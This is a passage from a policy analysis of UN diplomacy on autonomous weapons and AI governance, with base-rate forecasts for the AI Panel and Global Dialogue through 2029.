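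Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, separately in Geneva. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 governments created a Group of Governmental Experts. Unlike the closed cyber groups, this group is open to all the treaty's parties.

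The group's latest mandate was to formulate elements of an agreement by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*). A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That left a review conference in November to decide the harder question of whether to negotiate a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November, in the thirteenth year of talks, they instructed the expert group to "elaborate" an international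 instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will not decide whether it should be binding until the group has drafted it.

Opinions of this result differ. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) stressed the opening it created. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

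The critics have the better case on substance because governments have again put off deciding what kind of agreement they want. Still, the expert group may now draft an agreement instead of listing its elements, which is a real step.

The decision rule mattered here as it did in the cyber talks. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. If all of them are parties to the convention, they make up more than three-quarters of its members, enough for the two-thirds majority that the cybercrime committee could use. But a vote would probably have produced a treaty that the United States and Russia refused to join, and powers like these are the ones that the people most worried about these weapons most want to restrain.

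These talks are the best available check on whether the older cases are a useful guide to AI, because they concern AI itself and involve today's governments under a consensus rule. Their result closely resembles that of the cyber talks, which suggests that the major powers negotiate in the same way despite the differences in technology. But weapons are an especially hard subject, and governments may be more flexible on child safety or training for officials.

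### What carries over and what does not

These findings from the older forums should hold for AI:

- Where governments decide by consensus, a few major powers can keep a text vague or put off the main decision.
- Governments that welcome help for poorer countries do not thereby commit themselves to paying for it.
- An idea from a UN forum has more effect once a body with money or legal power takes it up.
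- Small states gain a hearing from universal membership even when the forum agrees on little.

These are unsafe to carry over:

- The 17 years that the cyber norms took are a poor guide to timing. AI may force governments to decide sooner, or make a detailed text obsolete before they finish it.
- Training and a shared vocabulary had a decade or more to influence internet policy. Officials who learn about AI in 2026 may find much of that knowledge out of date within a few years.
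- The closed cyber group gave American and Chinese officials a place to meet when their own talks had stopped. The two governments now have a direct channel on AI, so they need the UN less.

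## Forecasting what the AI bodies will produce by 2030

The Panel and the Dialogue will produce speeches, briefs and summaries whatever happens, so in 2030 supporters and critics could disagree about whether these amount to success, with no way to settle the argument. A useful forecast needs questions with deadlines and answers that anyone could look up. The starting point for each question is the base rate, which is how often something similar happened in the older forums. Differences between AI and the earlier cases are then reasons to move that number up or down.

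### When the review of the Compact takes place

Two of the questions depend on the review of the Global Digital Compact, which will receive the "common understandings" and may decide the future of both AI bodies. Tanner and colleagues say the review will be in May 2027, alongside the second Dialogue, while New York University's Center on International Cooperation says September 2027.

The Compact's wording rules out a review in May 2027. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* quotes the decision to hold the review during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and runs for a year. The Assembly's 2025 review of the information society summit refers to a "2027 high-level meeting" on the Compact, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20*, which leaves September to December 2027. Some confusion may come from the Pact for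 the Future, the larger agreement to which the Compact is an annex. The Pact's review is in September 2028, according to the Global Governance Innovation Network's *Taking Forward the Pact for the Future* (2026), an invitation to a UN event.

The meeting will most likely be in September 2027, because leaders will be in New York then for the Assembly's opening. But the president of the Assembly has until that month to appoint the diplomats who will consult governments on the arrangements, so the meeting could happen later. The deadline for the first question is therefore September 2028, when the 82nd session ends.

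### Six questions

| Question | What counts as yes | Deadline | Base rate (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do governments agree on "common understandings"? | Governments adopt a text without a vote; a summary by the co-chairs does not count | September 2028 | 69 | 50 |
| Does the Dialogue continue? | A third session takes place | End of 2028 | 80 | 80 |
| Does the Panel report every year? | It publishes a summary report in 2027, 2028 and 2029 | End of 2029 | 67 | 70 |
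| Do governments set specific duties for developers of the most capable AI systems? | A UN body of governments adopts a text that names the developers and the act, such as testing before release | End of 2029 | 8 | 15 |
| Do governments open talks on a binding AI agreement? | A UN body orders negotiations on a treaty about civilian AI | End of 2029 | 8 | 10 |
| Does UN wording enter national rules? | Binding rules in at least three countries name the Panel or the Dialogue as a source | End of 2029 | 13 | 25 |

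### A text of common understandings

The UN's digital negotiations succeeded in 10 of 14 cases, or 71 per cent. Four of the six closed expert groups on cyber security reached consensus, as did both open working groups. Governments adopted all four texts of the information society summit by consensus, but neither group on enhanced cooperation agreed on anything.

Raw percentages mislead when there are few cases. The open working groups succeeded twice out of twice, which would imply that such a group can never fail. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

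(successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (10 + 1) / (14 + 2) = 11/16, or about 69 per cent

The rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the cases, every possible success rate was equally likely. On that assumption, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lies between about 49 and 86 per cent. The choice of cases adds to this uncertainty.

| Cases admitted | Agreed | Laplace's rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
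| All 14 | 10 of 14 | 69 |
| The summit counted as two meetings, not four texts | 8 of 12 | 64 |
| The 14, plus the summit reviews of 2015 and 2025 | 12 of 16 | 72 |
| The 14, plus three AI decisions since 2024 | 12 of 17 | 68 |
| The 14 without the summit | 6 of 10 | 58 |
| Only talks open to every state | 6 of 6 | 88 |
| Only the enhanced-cooperation groups | 0 of 2 | 25 |

Governments adopted two of the three AI decisions, the Compact and the resolution creating the two bodies, without a vote. The United States forced a vote on the third, the appointment of the Panel's members.

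Most of these choices give a figure between 58 and 72 per cent. The highest and lowest figures come from the two comparisons that seem closest. The consultations of 2027 will be open to all governments, like the talks that always succeeded, but their subject, who should govern a technology and how, is closer to the one the enhanced-cooperation groups failed on. Because there are good arguments for both comparisons, the full set is a reasonable place to start.

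The number is easier to adjust as odds. A probability of 11/16 means odds of 11 to 5, or 2.2 to 1. The main reason to lower them is American opposition, which hardened during 2026. Halving them to 1.1 to 1 seems about right. A larger cut would be too much because, at the summit review of December 2025, the United States seemed ready to call a vote but let the text pass.

The task itself is easy. The UN General Assembly asked only for common understandings on "priority areas", and a list of topics might satisfy that. The first co-chairs have already identified four areas of convergence. The Center on International Cooperation says the protection of children stood out as a theme, and G7 leaders have adopted a declaration on children's safety online. These advantages bring the odds back up by perhaps a third, to about 1.5 to 1.

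But governments have not agreed how they will make decisions, or whether the result needs their formal approval. The new co-chairs may find it safer to write down what they heard and call it an understanding, as their predecessors did with "emerging convergence". Reducing the odds by a quarter to account for this brings them back to about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52 per cent, or about 50.

Each adjustment is a judgement. Someone who expects the United States to be more determined could reasonably cut the odds to a quarter at the first step instead of a half. If the other steps stayed the same, the result would be about 35 per cent.

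If one government insisted on a vote, the majority could still adopt the understandings in the General Assembly, as it did with the Panel's membership. This possibility adds about 15 points, so the chance that governments adopt some text, with or without a vote, is closer to 65 per cent. But an understanding on AI adopted over American objections would matter much less, because most of the leading developers are American.

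If a text does emerge, its firmest passages will probably concern children, skills and access to the technology. EJIL: Talk! calls access the one recurring theme that "could actually deliver some commitments", since delegations' statements in Geneva offered little on where governments should deal with threats to peace or security. Such a text would resemble those of the information society summit, with the same risk that nobody funds its promises.

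### Whether the Dialogue survives

The General Assembly renewed the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) twice and then made it permanent. Counting these as three renewals in three attempts, Laplace's rule gives a renewal probability of 80 per cent (4/5). Governments also followed both open working groups on cyber security with another open body, five of the six expert groups with another expert group, and one of the two enhanced-cooperation groups with a second. With the IGF, that makes 11 of 13 cases, for which Laplace's rule again gives 80 per cent (12/15).

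For the Dialogue, the reasons to raise or lower this number roughly cancel out. No government can veto a renewal, because the Assembly can decide by majority vote, and many developing countries want the forum. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, observes that the states with the least leverage defend the universal venue most strongly. Even if the 2027 review ends without a decision, the instruction to meet annually stays in force.

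The practical obstacles are a lack of money and of a host event after 2027. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, noted that the UN's digital office had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026) describes the Assembly's budget as under strain. Governments looking for savings might fold the Dialogue into an existing meeting, such as the IGF. That would count as a no, although some of the discussion would continue.

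International organisations seldom die, but many survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations and found about 52 per cent alive and working, about 10 per cent dead and nearly 38 per cent "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress on their purpose. Zombies therefore made up more than two in five of the survivors.

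If the Dialogue has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and survivors have a 58 per cent chance of being active, the chance that it survives and is active is about 46 per cent. That is generous, because Gray linked an organisation's vitality to a secretariat that can attract able staff and act with some independence, and the Dialogue has no secretariat of its own. A fairer estimate is 35 per cent. The comparison is loose, because Gray studied organisations with members and budgets, while the Dialogue is a two-day meeting.

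The Dialogue would be active if other bodies used its discussions, for example if ITU changed a training programme to match its conclusions. It would be a zombie if it held the same sessions every year and published a summary with the same four areas of convergence.

### A Panel report every year

The Panel has to succeed in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, so even a high chance each year leaves real doubt that it will succeed in all three. If the chance were 90 per cent each year and the years were independent, the combined chance would be 73 per cent.

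The closest precedent among the older forums is the last cyber working group, which adopted a report every year from 2022 to 2025, although governments on opposite sides of a war had to accept each one. The Panel also delivered its preliminary report on time in 2026. By Laplace's rule, the chance of another success after these five is 6/7. If that happens, the chance of the next is 7/8, and if that also happens, the chance of a third is 8/9. The chance of all three is therefore 6/9, or 67 per cent.

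The first two reports look more likely than that calculation suggests. Governments do not approve the Panel's text, so they cannot delay it, and the members produced their first report within four months of their first meeting. The 2029 report is more doubtful because the members' terms end that February. The Secretary-General must find 40 candidates and the Assembly must appoint them in time to write a report the same year. Chances of 95, 90 and 80 per cent for the three years give a 68 per cent chance of a report in every year, or about 70 per cent.

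Sources disagree on whether the Panel's 2026 document was its first annual report or only a preliminary one, so the question starts from 2027. A report would count regardless of quality, even if it were thin and repeated published research. It would also count if Panel members had disagreed in private.

### Duties for developers

Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for something close to specific duties for developers. According to a United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the discussion on safe and secure AI, recalled on the second day of the Geneva session his call for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them.

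None of the ten agreed texts in the base rate gave companies a specific duty. The eleven cyber norms are addressed to states, and the summit's texts mostly describe the role companies should play. No successes in ten cases gives an estimated probability of 1/12, or 8 per cent.

The concentration of AI development and the recent incidents justify a higher estimate. A General Assembly resolution calling on developers to test their most capable models before release, or to report serious incidents, would need only a majority. It would not be binding, but it would meet Jurkovich's test for a norm because it would specify an actor and an action. A severe incident could produce the votes within weeks.

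Governments' own priorities make such duties less likely. They ranked capacity-building first in their submissions to the Dialogue, and they removed from the draft resolution a declaration that companies could have endorsed. The chance that any UN body of governments adopts such duties by the end of 2029 is about 15 per cent. The chance that the Dialogue produces the text is perhaps 5 per cent, because the Security Council and the Assembly can act more quickly.

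### A mandate for binding rules

A treaty mandate is too rare an event to count by group. It makes more sense to ask how many years a subject usually spends at the UN before governments agree to negotiate binding rules on it. On four digital subjects, some governments have wanted a treaty:

- state behaviour in cyberspace, for 28 years
- oversight of the internet, for 23 years
- autonomous weapons, for 13 years
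- cybercrime, for about 10 years, counting from a UN crime congress that argued over a treaty in 2010 to the vote that set up the drafting committee in 2019

Only the last produced a clear mandate for a new treaty, which is one success in about 74 years of discussion. Laplace's rule, applied to those years, gives a 2/76 chance of such a mandate each year, or about 2.6 per cent. The chance over the three years from 2027 to 2029 is about 8 per cent.

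AI may move faster than the other subjects, and the cybercrime vote showed that a majority can start treaty talks against the wishes of the United States and the whole European Union. But Russia kept pressing for that treaty, and no government seems to be doing the same for a treaty on civilian AI. Raising the estimate modestly to 10 per cent allows for a crisis that prompts one to start.

Mishra and Manger suggested in 2025 that the Dialogue might discuss whether wider legal frameworks are needed, for example through the UN Human Rights Council. Such a discussion would not count as a mandate, and in the older forums similar discussions went on for decades. The talks on autonomous weapons do not count either, because the question covers only civilian AI, but a decision there in favour of binding rules would show that the major powers can change their positions.

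### UN wording in national law

Of the six forums whose texts were not treaties, none has a well-documented case of a binding national law that named the forum as its source. With no successes in six cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/8, or about 13 per cent. That is probably too low, because nobody seems to have counted such laws systematically, and some may have gone unnoticed.

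The chance is better for AI because many governments are now writing rules for it and need definitions, which they sometimes borrow. The European Union's AI Act, for example, closely follows the definition of an AI system adopted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Panel could supply similar wording, such as a definition of an AI agent or an AI incident. Its 40 experts come from every UN region, which might make that wording more acceptable to governments outside the OECD. The Dialogue is a less likely source because its summaries contain little that a legislator could use.

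The OECD's wording is already in use, and countries that trade with Europe have a commercial reason to copy European law. The forecast is therefore 25 per cent. A looser test, such as whether any national AI strategy quotes the Panel, would almost certainly be met somewhere, so we would learn very little from it.

### What others expect and propose

Most published hopes for the Dialogue are higher than these numbers. Rein Tammsaar, its co-chair in 2026, wanted a moment comparable to the founding of the UN. Mishra and Manger thought the resolution's explicit mandates and timelines showed the Assembly had learned from past failures, but warned that money and political will would decide the outcome.

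The most detailed plan comes from New York University. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed that governments negotiate a single "roadmap" with six annexes:

| Annex | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of frontier models | Shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure |
| Information integrity | A negotiated declaration on synthetic media, elections and the duties of platforms |
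| Access to infrastructure | Shared computing power, multilingual data and a voluntary fund |
| Governments' own use of AI | Minimum standards for buying, auditing and supervising systems |
| Compatibility of national rules | Common documentation and templates for recognising each other's rules |
| Institutions | A paper setting out options such as a council or an observatory |

Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap would take 24 months, with six for consultation, twelve for thematic discussion and six for drafting and negotiation. Even if work had begun when the roadmap was published in January 2026, it would finish in January 2028, probably after the review of the Compact. The roadmap also assumed that governments would endorse its six annexes early on, but the first Dialogue ended instead with four general areas of convergence. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as "a non-negotiating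 format", which fits poorly with their plan to submit a negotiated text to the Assembly. The chance that governments adopt the whole roadmap by the end of 2029 is below 5 per cent.

Parts of it are more promising. Standards for governments' own use of AI would not need any developer's consent, and every government could apply them. The paper on institutions is even easier, since the Secretary-General would write it. The annex on frontier models would matter most for safety but faces the most opposition.

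Schoemaker prefers to connect existing arrangements instead of building new ones. He also proposes peer review, in which governments examine one another's policies, and cites the UN's human rights reviews as evidence that this can change behaviour without legal force. Peer review would be cheap and suit a forum with no power to punish. But the last cyber working group could not even agree on how to track progress, and the United States would probably object to such reviews of its AI policy.

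Expectations for funding also exceed what earlier forums raised. Schoemaker's list of projects awaiting the next Secretary-General includes a proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI and a training network, with centres that governments have nominated in more than twenty countries. The fund would need about 470 times what the summit's Digital Solidarity Fund raised. The network has better prospects because it can use existing institutions.

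Campaign groups want the second Dialogue to pay more attention to rights. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* calls for a more inclusive, rights-based and effective framework. But EJIL: Talk! found that a rights-based approach divides governments and suggested building on access instead. Governments could partly satisfy both sides by agreeing on protecting children, which fits either approach.

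### Signs to watch in 2027 and 2028

A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027, four months before the second Dialogue. The table lists the events that should change each number.

| Question | Signs that should raise it | Signs that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Common understandings | The co-chairs circulate a draft before May 2027; American diplomats propose wording | The United States says it will call a vote; governments are still arguing over how to decide in July 2027 |
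| Survival of the Dialogue | The review names a host event for 2028; a donor funds several years at once | A proposal to merge it with another meeting; no date for a third session by the end of 2027 |
| Yearly Panel reports | A full report before the May session; an open call for new members by mid-2028 | A main donor withdraws; members resign over independence |
| Duties for developers | The United States and China publish a shared definition of an AI incident; the Security Council adopts a text on advanced systems | The common understandings leave out safety |
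| Binding agreement | A group of governments tables a draft treaty; the autonomous weapons talks move towards binding rules in 2028 | The review endorses voluntary approaches only |
| National rules | The Panel publishes definitions; a regional body such as ASEAN or the African Union adopts them | New laws keep citing the OECD or European law |

If the United States announced that it would call a vote, the chance of reaching common understandings without one should fall from 50 per cent to about 15. If the co-chairs gave governments a draft in May and no major power rejected it, the chance should rise to about 70. A warm speech by a minister should hardly change it, because sixty ministers came to Geneva and the result was still a summary.

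The scope of the Compact's review also matters. Schoemaker explains that a wide review could compare all the main arrangements for governing digital technology, including those led by the United States and China, while a narrow one would only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. A narrow review would probably be easier to agree on, but the agreement would matter less. Governments will reveal their choice when they negotiate the arrangements for the meeting, well before ministers speak there.

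### How forecasts like these go wrong

The samples are small, and the cases are not independent, especially the six cyber expert groups. If each of the four families of cases counts once, at its own success rate, there are two and two-thirds successes in four, and Laplace's rule gives 61 per cent instead of 69. Figures such as 68.75 per cent are therefore more precise than the data support, and a difference of five points between two forecasts is not meaningful.

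Vague outcomes are a problem because people can decide afterwards what they meant. In 2027 someone will probably describe whatever the co-chairs publish as a common understanding. Whether it is one depends on whether governments adopted the text themselves, which the Assembly's records will show.

The Dialogue is much more likely to meet again than to produce a rule that anyone follows, and observers could easily mistake its survival for effectiveness. Its supporters will be able to cite growing numbers of sessions, participants and submissions, as the IGF's supporters do, but these numbers will rise even if no government changes its policy.

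The last three outcomes in the list would show an effect more clearly. Their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied, because a severe AI accident or a change of policy in Washington would make all three more likely. The chance that at least one happens by the end of 2029 is between 25 per cent, the highest of the three probabilities, and 50 per cent, their sum, however the outcomes are connected.

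In 2030 anyone can score the six forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50 per cent for every question scores 0.25. If the six probabilities are well calibrated, their expected score is about 0.17. This is only modestly better than guessing, mainly because three of the probabilities are close to 50 per cent.
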